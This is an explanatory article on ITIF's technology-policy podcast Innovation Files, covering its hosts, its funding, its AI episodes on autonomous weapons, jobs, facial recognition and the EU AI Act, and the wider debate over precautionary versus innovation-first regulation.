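# Innovation Files: ITIF's technology policy podcast and its stance on AI regulation

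## The podcast, its hosts and the think tank behind it

*Innovation Files* is an interview podcast about technology policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, launched it in May 2020 and had released about 100 episodes by the summer of 2025. Most concern trade, competition with China, antitrust or the economics of innovation. On artificial intelligence, the hosts and several guests argued that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development. That means applying the law to what people do with AI, such as fraud or discrimination in lending, without requiring developers to test or document their models or limit training. Legislators in Washington, Brussels and the American states have faced the same choice.

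The format hardly changed in five years. Robert Atkinson and Jackie Whisman question one guest, occasionally two, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. ITIF posts a short description, a reading list and a transcript. ITIF (2021) labels its transcript of an episode on workforce education "Auto-Transcript", so software produced the text, and stray words in such transcripts may be transcription errors.

ITIF (2020) announced the show on 20 May 2020, with four episodes about the pandemic already available. The oldest, with Willy Shih of Harvard Business School on supply chains, is dated 5 May 2020 in the episode list of ITIF's *Innovation Files*. Another covered the "techlash", the turn of press, public and political opinion against large technology companies from the late 2010s. The hosts kept returning to this theme.

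Episodes came out weekly in the summer of 2020, about every two weeks in 2021 and roughly once a month from 2023. Only three interviews appeared in 2025. The last of them, on 7 July, was with Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It was still at the top of the show's page, ITIF's *Innovation Files Podcast*, in June 2026. ITIF's *Podcasts*, which covers all of the think tank's shows, had no newer interview by the two hosts on 25 November 2026. The listing on Audible shows one later item in the feed, from January 2026, which introduces a separate ITIF antitrust podcast called *Creative Discussion*. ITIF has not announced the end of *Innovation Files*, but the show's longest previous gap was under five months, and this one has lasted 17.

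Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for 20 years. He has a doctorate in city and regional planning and earlier worked for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank. According to his ITIF staff biography, *Robert D. Atkinson*, every administration from Clinton's to Biden's appointed him to an advisory body. He retired as president at the end of April 2026 and is now a senior fellow. In October 2026 he spoke in a public debate, opposing the motion that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

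Whisman joined ITIF in 2014 and is its chief development officer ("development" usually means fundraising in American usage). ITIF's *Contributors* describes her job as building relationships with "stakeholders in industry, government, and the nonprofit sector". One of the podcast's two interviewers therefore also manages the think tank's relations with industry.

Daniel Castro became ITIF's president on 4 May 2026. He has been at the think tank since 2007 and directed its Center for Data Innovation, which works on data and AI policy. He was a guest on the podcast twice, and he wrote much of what ITIF has published on AI.

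### What ITIF wants, and who pays for it

In its statement of first principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and says policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It also calls for "limited, but smart state action" in the same statement, so its programme is not libertarian. ITIF takes credit for ideas behind federal spending on regional technology hubs and clean energy. It wants government to pay for research, help strategic industries, and regulate in ways that hinder innovation as little as possible.

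Whisman's standard introduction on the show calls ITIF the world's top-ranked think tank for science and technology policy. The ranking comes from the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which The Washington Diplomat describes as the work of James McGann at the University of Pennsylvania. ITIF (2018) reported that the 2017 edition moved it from second to first in that category. McGann (2016), in *2015 Global Go To Think Tank Index*, thanked more than 4,750 participants, including academics, journalists and policymakers, but also donors and think tank staff. The index measures reputation, so a high rank shows that people in the field think well of ITIF's work. This is some evidence of influence but very little evidence that ITIF is right about a particular rule.

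ITIF had revenue of $5.8 million in the year to February 2025, according to Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation*, a page that republishes the think tank's tax filings. Contributions made up $5.25 million of that, about 90 percent. ITIF spent $6.9 million that year, leaving a deficit of $1.1 million. Its revenue had peaked at $8.3 million in the filing for 2022.

The filings do not name the contributors, but ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. As of July 2026, the list has about 60 entries and includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic. It also includes drug companies, telephone and cable companies, film studios, a railway and a few family foundations. It gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate what share of ITIF's budget comes from companies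 that build or sell AI.

Critics have long objected to these ties. In February 2017 ITIF published a report arguing that journalists had become too pessimistic about technology. Gizmodo responded by examining tax forms, which showed that four trade associations, for cable companies, wireless companies, information technology firms and film studios, had together given ITIF about $828,000 between 2011 and 2014. Gizmodo also pointed out that ITIF had criticised municipal broadband, which the cable association opposed. ITIF replied that each supporter provided less than 10% of its budget. It compared itself to a newspaper that keeps its advertising and editorial staff separate, and said, "Contributors have no say in our policy analysis or editorial process."

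The figures are consistent with the first half of that reply. The four associations' gifts averaged about $207,000 a year over four years, roughly 6 percent of the revenue in ITIF's 2014 filing. That excludes any gifts companies made directly, which Gizmodo could not quantify.

The wall between donors and research is harder to judge, and it may not matter. Donors don't need to dictate conclusions to a think tank whose founder already holds them. They can pay for more of the work, which a wall does not prevent. The funding doesn't determine whether a given argument is sound. If Atkinson says that a testing requirement would burden small companies, that is true or false regardless of who pays his salary. But money can affect the choice of questions, evidence and guests, and anyone can check which guests a podcast has chosen.

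### The guests

ITIF's *Innovation Files* feed had 103 items at the end of May 2026. Of these, 101 were interviews and two were the first episodes of other ITIF podcasts, one on trade and one on antitrust.

| Year | Interviews | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from May) | 26 | 1 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4 |
| 2022 | 21 | 1 |
| 2023 | 13 | 1 |
| 2024 | 13 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 10 |

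The right-hand column is based on titles alone up to June 2021, because the list of ITIF's *Innovation Files* episodes gives nothing else for those months, and on titles and published descriptions after that. An episode counts if its main subject is AI or an AI product such as facial recognition. The ten guests are Robert Marks (military robots), Steven Shwartz and Pedro Domingos (the promise and the hype), Castro (facial recognition), Jack Shanahan (the Pentagon's use of AI), Arthur Herman (competition with China), Patrick Grady (European regulation), Nitin Mittal (AI in the workplace), Ryan Long (deepfakes) and Perault. Six of the ten appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A broader definition could bring the total to 15 by including James Bessen on automation and jobs, Dave Vasko on factory automation, Rian Whitton on robotics, Richard Mudge on driverless cars and Ashley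 Johnson on the legal liability of recommendation algorithms.

Most of the best-known guests came to discuss topics other than AI regulation. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, appeared in April 2022 with his colleague Katherine Boyle to discuss investment in the national interest, according to the listing on Metacast (2022). Chris Miller, author of the semiconductor history *Chip War*, appeared in January 2023. Three members of Congress appeared in the podcast's first summer: the Democrats Suzan DelBene and Derek Kilmer and the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Other guests included the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the economist Nick Bloom.

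Two of the ten AI interviews were with people from ITIF's own data policy centre: Castro, who was on staff, and Grady, who had recently left. Three other guests worked for companies now on ITIF's donor list. Susie Armstrong of Qualcomm discussed wireless networks, and in later episodes of *Innovation Files*, Kebharu Smith of Amazon discussed counterfeit goods and Murray Thom of D-Wave discussed quantum computing. The list, which does not include Andreessen Horowitz, covers a single recent year, so it does not show whether the three companies were donors when their employees appeared.

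No episode title or description presents a guest as a defender of precautionary rules for AI, or as someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. In five years, the hosts seem never to have invited an opponent on AI to argue the other side, though guests may have conceded points to that side in conversation, and the hosts could have presented its case themselves. ITIF does feature opponents elsewhere. In August 2026, its antitrust podcast replayed a debate between ITIF's Joseph Coniglio and Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute over a bill to restrain large technology platforms.

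### Precaution and innovation

The missing guests would have argued for some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may restrict a technology before harm is proved if the possible harm is serious. Castro and his colleague Michael McLaughlin set out ITIF's objections in a 2019 paper, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. ITIF's alternative is the innovation principle, under which governments allow a new technology by default and regulate the harms that are shown or likely.

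The case for that default is mainly that delay does harm that is hard to see. Suppose a company has software that finds tumours in X-ray images, and a regulator holds it back for two years until the company can prove it safe. The delay protects patients if the software is bad, but if it is good, patients go without it for two years and never know. Officials have a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires, because approving a harmful product is likely to cause a scandal, while delaying a useful one draws very little attention. Supporters of the innovation principle add that nobody can foresee most uses of a general technology, good or bad, and that courts and regulators learn more from real cases than from imagined ones.

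How much of this counts against the precautionary principle depends on the version. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, governments must still find a serious threat and weigh the cost of acting. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of environmental scientists and activists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity. In its strongest form, the principle forbids a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

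The strong version of the precautionary principle has a well-known defect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it gives no guidance because it forbids every risky step, including bans and delays, which carry risks of their own. Banning or delaying the X-ray software, for example, would also be risky. ITIF's complaints about lost growth and slower adoption also apply most strongly to this version.

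They are much less effective against the weak version, which is fairly close to ITIF's own position. Both allow a government to act before harm has occurred, and both weigh the downsides of acting, but they differ on how much evidence a government needs. The innovation principle requires a harm to be shown or likely, while under weak precaution even an unlikely harm can justify action if it is severe enough.

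The main objection to ITIF's view builds on that difference and holds that waiting for proof works only when the damage can be repaired afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a new product will bring benefits worth 10 in its first year, but there is a 1 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, which a year of testing would reveal. If the damage from the fault could be repaired for 100, releasing the product at once carries an expected loss of 1 for a gain of 10, so the innovation principle correctly favors release. If the fault would instead do permanent damage worth 5,000, the expected loss is 50, and testing first is better even though the harm is no more likely. A rule based only on whether harm is likely would treat the two cases alike. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. They argued that when better information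 is on its way, keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which is lost if someone takes an irreversible step.

Defenders of the innovation principle have two serious replies. The first is that delay can also be irreversible, since a patient can die waiting for a treatment and a country that loses an industry to a rival may never recover it. The second is that the example assumes a 1 percent probability, but nobody can measure the probability for a technology without precedent, and anyone free to pick both a small probability and an enormous loss can justify restricting almost anything. The second reply is strong against speculation but weaker where there is some evidence of how the harm would happen. It also raises a problem for ITIF, because someone who cannot estimate the probability of a disaster has no basis for calling it negligible.

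## 2020 to 2022: military robots, jobs and facial recognition

Before ChatGPT, the hosts argued for leaving AI developers alone partly because they thought AI's abilities were limited. They made this case in two August 2020 interviews, one about weapons and one about jobs. In 2021 they turned to press coverage of technology companies and to facial recognition, which they thought had an undeserved bad reputation.

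### Robert Marks on autonomous weapons

In the 10 August 2020 episode, *The Case for Killer Robots, With Robert Marks*, Marks defended autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Marks is a computer engineer at Baylor University. At the time, he also directed an AI centre at the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design.

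Marks first argued that an AI arms race with rivals had already begun and that the United States was a little behind. He compared AI to codebreaking, radar and the atomic bomb, which had helped win the Second World War. He didn't think a ban could work, because nobody could check whether states were obeying it. Building a nuclear weapon requires purifying uranium, but an armed drone needs only cheap parts and software. Marks mentioned a young man in New England who had built one for about $500. He thought the only option left was to stay ahead and prepare countermeasures.

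He also rejected drawing a legal line at autonomy. He pointed out that Israel's Harpy missile had been in use for about 15 years. It can circle over an area by itself until a radar beam hits it, then follow the beam down and destroy the radar. Marks thought a weapon should be judged by whether it does what its designers intended. He held programmers and testers responsible for that, and commanders responsible for how they use the weapon.

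Atkinson went further, arguing that robots "can actually be more ethical than human operators". Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some kill innocent people on purpose, while robots "follow their code". The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a more careful version of this argument, adding that a machine has no need to protect itself and can hold its fire when in doubt. But a robot can only follow a rule that someone can write down, and whether a man with raised arms is surrendering depends on context. A system that learns from data doesn't follow rules that anyone wrote. Marks himself said in the same interview that AI had no common sense.

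Marks's account of responsibility has a related gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander if neither could have foreseen what a learning machine would do. Marks can answer this objection for weapons like the Harpy, whose target gives off a distinctive signal and whose behaviour testers can predict, but his answer is much weaker for a weapon that has to tell fighters from civilians.

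Events since 2020 have supported Marks's points about cost and rivals. Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. In December 2024, 166 states backed a United Nations resolution calling for talks on autonomous weapons, and Russia voted against it. But his point about verification is weaker than it looks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either. The Soviet Union secretly broke it for years, as Marks would have predicted, but most other members appear to have kept to it.

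Marks was more cautious about drones that lose contact with their operators. He asked what American forces should have done if Iran had jammed the link to the remotely controlled drone they used to kill the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. He said that letting the drone continue by itself was probably unwise, and that they might have had to call off the mission. Manufacturers have responded to constant jamming in Ukraine with drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, so competition of the kind Marks described has weakened the restraint he recommended.

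### What Marks said AI would never do

Marks told the hosts that AI "will never be creative" and "will never understand". As evidence that it lacked common sense, he cited the Winograd schema, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. In one of Levesque's sentences, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the reader must work out what "it" refers to. A person sees at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". Grammar alone doesn't settle this, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers. Citing the economist Gary Smith, Marks said that AI got these two-answer questions right about 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

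The figure was out of date. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the scores close to guessing came from a 2016 competition. By May 2019 a system had reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 questions. By November 2019, nine months before Marks spoke, another had reached 90.1 percent.

In 2019, the team behind the 90.1 percent result also built WinoGrande, a much larger test of the same kind, on which people score about 94 percent. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, measured 94.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the English version and 83.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off. Both models are now more than a year old. The translators also found that 89 of the 1,767 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so small differences between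 high scores mean little.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original test's creators, concluded that a system can solve Winograd schemas without common sense, so solving them doesn't prove that AI has it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of these researchers in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence. Marks can no longer use the schemas as evidence, but his broader claim about understanding is still open.

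A harder test of his claim about creativity came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

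People still disagree about whether this was creative. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, which this one doesn't. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström describes a colleague who still thought AI incapable of creativity because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström thinks the colleague was moving the goalposts.

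Marks could defend his position by comparing AI to a pencil, as he did in Mind Matters' *Marks* (2022), where he also said that people must define creativity before they can discuss it usefully. If AI is a pencil, Alpöge deserves all the credit for the proof, and anyone else who uses AI deserves all the credit for the result. But then no achievement could count against Marks's claim, so legislators can't use it to predict what AI will be able to do.

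### James Bessen on automation and jobs

Two weeks after the Marks episode, the hosts interviewed James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, about automation and jobs, which Whisman called Atkinson's favourite topic to argue about. In ITIF's *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen*, he explained why machines that take over part of a job can increase the number of people doing it. In the nineteenth century, output per textile worker rose about twentyfold, yet the number of textile workers kept growing. Each yard of cloth took less labour, so competition pushed the price down, and people bought so much more cloth that mills needed more workers.

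An example shows when this works. Suppose 100 weavers, each paid $100, make 1,000 yards of cloth. Wages are the only cost, so a yard sells for $10. A new loom then halves the labour needed for each yard, and competition halves the price.

| | Yards sold | Price per yard | Total spent on cloth | Weavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loom | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 | 100 |
| After, if demand triples | 3,000 | $5 | $15,000 | 150 |
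| After, if demand rises by half | 1,500 | $5 | $7,500 | 75 |

Sales have to double for the weavers to break even. Early in an industry's life, sales may well double, because many people want the product but can't afford it. Later, everyone has enough, and a lower price brings in few new sales. Bessen said this had already happened in textiles, where automation now tends to cut jobs. He expected AI to arrive mostly in services such as finance and healthcare, where he saw plenty of unmet demand.

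The mechanism also fails if a company with little competition keeps the savings instead of lowering its price, or if the machine takes over the whole job. If no part of the job is left for people, demand can grow tenfold without creating any work for weavers. Job gains can also be temporary. In Bessen's own example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose. That number has since fallen well below its peak as customers moved to banking online.

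Atkinson asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual job, though he didn't expect it because AI was "just code". Bessen ruled out mass unemployment in the next 10 to 20 years but was much less certain about the next 50 or 100. But he also reported that in a Dutch study he had worked on, workers were more likely to leave firms that automated, and some lost income while out of work.

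In November 2023 Atkinson made a broader version of the argument at the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where senators consulted experts on AI. Atkinson (2023) told them that change would probably be gradual, and manageable if Congress did more to help displaced workers. He wrote that American productivity had grown about sevenfold since 1900 and unemployment was no higher. Money saved through automation goes back into the economy as lower prices, higher wages or profits, and people spend it on something else.

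In the bottom row of the table, buyers spend $2,500 less on cloth. If they spend that money on other things that take as much labour, it pays for 25 jobs, the same number that weaving lost. In the middle row, the extra $5,000 spent on cloth comes out of other purchases, so the 50 new weaving jobs replace 50 jobs elsewhere. Bessen's mechanism explains which industries gain or lose workers, while Atkinson's concerns total employment. Total employment stays level only if the new spending still goes to things that people make, and the 25 weavers who lost their jobs may not be the people who get the 25 new ones.

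In the best-known forecast of job losses, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Atkinson answered it well by pointing out that employment of insurance underwriters, whom they had ranked among the most threatened workers, had grown 16.4 percent by the end of 2021. He was less convincing about the limits of AI. His list of tasks AI could not do included plumbing and firefighting, which still look fairly safe, but also consulting, much of which is research and writing that AI models now do.

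The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him on total employment but goes against him on young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Neither result proves that AI is the cause, since higher interest rates or over-hiring during the pandemic may have hit the same occupations harder than others.

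Still, Atkinson had hoped for a different pattern. In 2020 he told Bessen that AI might mainly remove low-wage jobs, such as cashiers and ticket takers, though Bessen's Dutch data didn't show this. By 2023 he had conceded that language models might affect some knowledge jobs more. Some of his proposals to the Senate, such as better unemployment insurance, were for people who had lost a job, but more of them concerned education. He wanted high schools to teach more statistics and computer science, and more students to attend career and technical colleges. Those changes might help future students, but they would do little for someone who has already graduated and can't find a first job.

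### Nirit Weiss-Blatt and the techlash

The hosts often blamed the press for such fears. On 5 April 2021 they discussed this with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had just written a book on the techlash. In ITIF's *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash* (2021), she described decades of mostly flattering coverage, in which the biggest technology stories of a typical year were product launches and scandals drew far less attention. That changed in 2017, and reporters followed the leading newspapers in covering the same scandals from the same angle. Companies made things worse with near-identical apologies that blamed bad actors and promised that "our work will never be done".

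This only partly supported the hosts, because if coverage had been too soft for decades, some of the techlash was a correction. Weiss-Blatt said her research had started from the criticism that technology reporters weren't tough enough. Atkinson complained that they wrote about biased facial recognition systems and ignored the unbiased ones, which he compared to reporting only on the vaccines that don't work. Weiss-Blatt replied that journalists see it as their job to point out even a small share of bad products, so that companies fix them. Atkinson's comparison suits a buyer who can choose the better product, but a person whose face the police are searching for has no say in which software the police use.

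Atkinson chose a poor example of unfair coverage. Google's Street View cars had picked up data from home wifi networks, which he called a harmless accident. But the Federal Communications Commission had reported in 2012 that a Google engineer intentionally wrote code to collect that data, and that the data included emails and passwords. The commission fined Google for obstructing its investigation, though not for the collection itself.

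Weiss-Blatt later became a critic of "AI doomerism", critics' label for the view that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. She writes the newsletter AI Panic, according to Freethink's *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*, and has accused the media of a blind spot in covering the subject.

### Daniel Castro on facial recognition

By the summer of 2021 about a dozen American cities had restricted facial recognition. Castro argued on 12 July, in ITIF's *A Doorman for the Masses*, that they had acted on bad evidence. He distinguished verification from identification. Verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks, while identification searches a database for a matching face. Facial analysis is a different technology that guesses traits such as age or sex. The best-known study of bias, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested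 facial analysis, and Castro was right that journalists often reported it as a finding about recognition.

He also criticised the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose test of Amazon's software had falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. The ACLU accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, while Amazon recommended 99 percent. But 80 percent was the software's default, so a police force that didn't change the setting would have run the same risk of false matches.

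Both sides also relied on a December 2019 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Atkinson had told Weiss-Blatt that about 10 of the 100 systems NIST tested had "zero bias". He repeated the claim in ITIF's *‘Regulation by Outrage’ Is a Detriment to Emerging Technologies, With Patrick Grady* (2023), but changed the figures to the top 20 out of "80 or 90". Castro was more careful, saying that NIST had tested perhaps 200 algorithms and that the most accurate ones for identification had "undetectable differences" between demographic groups.

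The NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka had run 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. They found some highly accurate identification algorithms with no detectable difference between groups in false positives, which are matches between two different people. But in verification, false positive rates across the algorithms often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and were generally highest for people from Africa and East Asia. The "zero bias" claim overgeneralizes a result about one type of error in one type of search.

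Castro defended the verification algorithms by saying that the best of them make very few mistakes for most groups, with false positive rates of around 0.1 or 0.3 percent. Even rates that low can differ significantly between groups. If software wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 strangers from one group and 3 in 1,000 from another, the second group faces three times the risk, or 2,000 more mistakes per million strangers checked.

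Castro made a stronger point when he said that judging facial recognition by the average of all 189 algorithms is like judging airline safety by including home-built planes. That argument holds if police forces buy the best software and use it well, but no federal law required them to. He also said that a human always makes the final decision. Humans made the final decision in Detroit in January 2020, and police still arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed after software matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security footage.

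NIST has continued testing and now publishes how each algorithm's false positive rate varies with age, sex and region of birth. Accuracy has improved a great deal, but the gaps have not closed. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported in 2024 that false matches were still more common for some racial minorities.

Castro proposed minimum performance requirements for police systems, search warrants for prolonged surveillance, limits on use at protests, and a federal privacy law that would override state laws. These proposals regulate use, in line with ITIF's general position, but a performance minimum works only if someone tests the software before the police buy it. Developers submit software to NIST for testing voluntarily. Under Castro's rule, they would have to pass a test before selling to the police, which comes close to the duties on developers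 that ITIF opposes elsewhere.

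## 2023 and 2024: the EU AI Act and fears of catastrophe

In 2023 the hosts discussed the European Union's planned AI Act, which would put duties on AI developers. The European Commission had proposed the Act, a single AI law for all member countries, in April 2021, and legislators were still negotiating over it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Patrick Grady, who followed the bill from Brussels for the Center for Data Innovation, explained it in ITIF's *‘Regulation by Outrage’ Is a Detriment to Emerging Technologies*. The episode came out in September 2023 but was probably recorded around the end of March, because Grady mentions that a letter calling for a halt to AI development had appeared in the past week.

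### Patrick Grady on the AI Act

Grady said that American regulators look at what a technology does, while the EU was regulating the technology itself. Atkinson gave examples of the American approach. The Food and Drug Administration covers AI in medical devices, credit law covers AI in credit reports, and car safety rules cover AI in cars. Nobody regulates search engines, so he saw no reason to regulate a chatbot inside one.

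The contrast was less sharp than they suggested. The bill's strictest requirements applied to "high-risk" uses in eight areas. Euronews (2025) gives sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications as examples. These requirements regulated how AI is used, as ITIF asks, but the EU wanted sellers to meet many of them before the sale.

Grady objected that the eight areas were too broad and lumped unlike risks together. He said that deciding who gets welfare payments is plainly different from using AI in a classroom, but the bill treated them the same. Negotiators were already working on part of this problem, and drafts from February 2023 limited the category to systems that pose a significant risk of harm, according to Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament’s Position on the EU’s AI Act*. The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a listed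 system if, for instance, it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The developer decides whether a system is exempt and must document that decision, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. The systems that aren't exempt all face the same basic requirements, so Grady's objection still holds for them.

Grady's best point was that many "AI scandals" involved no advanced AI. He mentioned a famous Australian case that involved just a simple spreadsheet. This was presumably the Robodebt scheme, in which the government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The scheme assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights without work.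 A law about machine learning would not have covered this, so Grady wanted laws that apply regardless of the technology, like those against discrimination. But according to ITIF's *Patrick Grady* page, he proposed narrowing the Act's definition of AI to particular approaches, which would also have excluded Robodebt.

Atkinson couldn't see why Brussels should tell the French government not to discriminate against French citizens. Grady replied that a minimum standard is a kind of insurance, because it still applies when a different government takes over. Atkinson also said that the Dutch government had stopped and learned after a scandal. It did so only after the tax authority had spent several years wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

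### The ChatGPT amendment

Grady used "regulation by outrage" to describe an amendment that appeared in the European Parliament after ChatGPT became famous. It would have put AI systems that write complex text on the high-risk list. Grady said it would apply no matter how people used them, so writing a birthday card with ChatGPT would be considered as risky as using it to answer an asylum application. In a February article for the Center for Data Innovation, he had warned that the amendment would also cover harmless tools such as Grammarly, which corrects people's writing.

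The draft, as quoted in *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT*, covered systems intended to produce, from limited human input, complex text that would falsely appear to be a person's work. It exempted systems used exclusively for text that a human reviews and that someone takes legal responsibility for publishing. A newspaper's in-house writing tool could have been exempt, but ChatGPT could not, because people use it for all kinds of text. Grady was right about ChatGPT, but he was wrong that how a system is used made no difference. Grammarly was also a doubtful example, since it mostly corrects what a person has already written. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a reply to Grady, says his article attracted the most worried comments on LinkedIn, including some from the reply's own author, who had wanted to see the text of the draft.

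The Japan Times (2023) reported in April that the Commission's 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once, and that members of Parliament were racing to catch up. They were improvising, but they had found a real gap in the proposal, which sorted systems by their intended use and so had no obvious place for a product that can be used for almost anything.

Grady expected the amendment to fail, and it did. On 26 April, almost five months before ITIF released the episode, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators had deleted it. He also thought some version might survive in a footnote, but the outcome was very different. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* explains that the text Parliament approved in June kept chatbots off the high-risk list by default. But according to Fortune's *Europe’s A.I.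 Act enters the final stretch* (2023), the text also had a new article requiring developers of models such as OpenAI's GPT to assess and reduce their risks before release.

### Spreadsheets, steel bars and a wedding speech

Atkinson thought such duties made no sense. He had opened a talk in Ottawa by asking the audience to imagine a technology that could lead to an unfair loan refusal, a spoiled drug test or a bad investment, by which he meant spreadsheets. Governments don't regulate spreadsheets, he said, because it's your own fault if you make a mistake on one or buy a bad one.

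The comparison works for the loan, since a lender that illegally discriminates breaks the law whether a model, a spreadsheet or a clerk made the decision. It works less well for the tool, because a spreadsheet runs on formulas that somebody typed and anyone who opens the file can check. A language model's answers depend on billions of numbers set during training, and a bank that buys access to the model usually can't inspect them or find out what data the developer used. If 1,000 companies build products on a model with a hidden fault, each has to discover it separately and only the developer can repair it at the source, which is a good reason for the developer to test first. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* accordingly distinguishes general-purpose models from the systems that companies build on them.

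Unlike a blank spreadsheet, a model can also give users knowledge they lack, such as how to make a weapon. Laws on use can punish the person who makes the weapon, but perhaps only after an attack. But testing the model doesn't remove the need for rules on use, because a developer can't foresee what all 1,000 companies will do.

In his second example, Atkinson was using ChatGPT to write a speech for his son's wedding. He imagined also asking it whether to give Whisman a raise and being told no because she has blonde hair. He asked how anyone could regulate the two uses differently. Grady said the developer would be responsible, which would be impossible. But the Act does separate them. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* describes draft guidelines that require providers to set out a general-purpose system's possible uses so that each can be assessed for risk. The speech raises no high-risk question,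 while a decision about pay falls under employment. Under Article 25, an employer who uses an ordinary chatbot for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Atkinson himself could therefore bear the burden in his example, which is consistent with his view that mistakes are the user's fault.

He opposed a proposed ban on facial recognition by public authorities, arguing that by the same logic Europe should ban steel, because governments can put people behind bars. He trusted courts, legislators and a free press to prevent abuse, and he wanted cameras used to look for abducted children and bank robbers but not to identify everyone who walks past. Article 5 of the final Act makes a similar distinction. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding abduction victims and people suspected of certain serious crimes, including armed robbery.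 Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority.

### The Act in force

The Act became law in August 2024. All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act's *Article 55* requires developers of those models to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

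Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, called this a shift from reactive to proactive regulation but questioned how well it could be enforced. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to order a developer to withdraw it (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

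Meanwhile the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 (Commission can enforce them from August 2026) |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | December 2027 |
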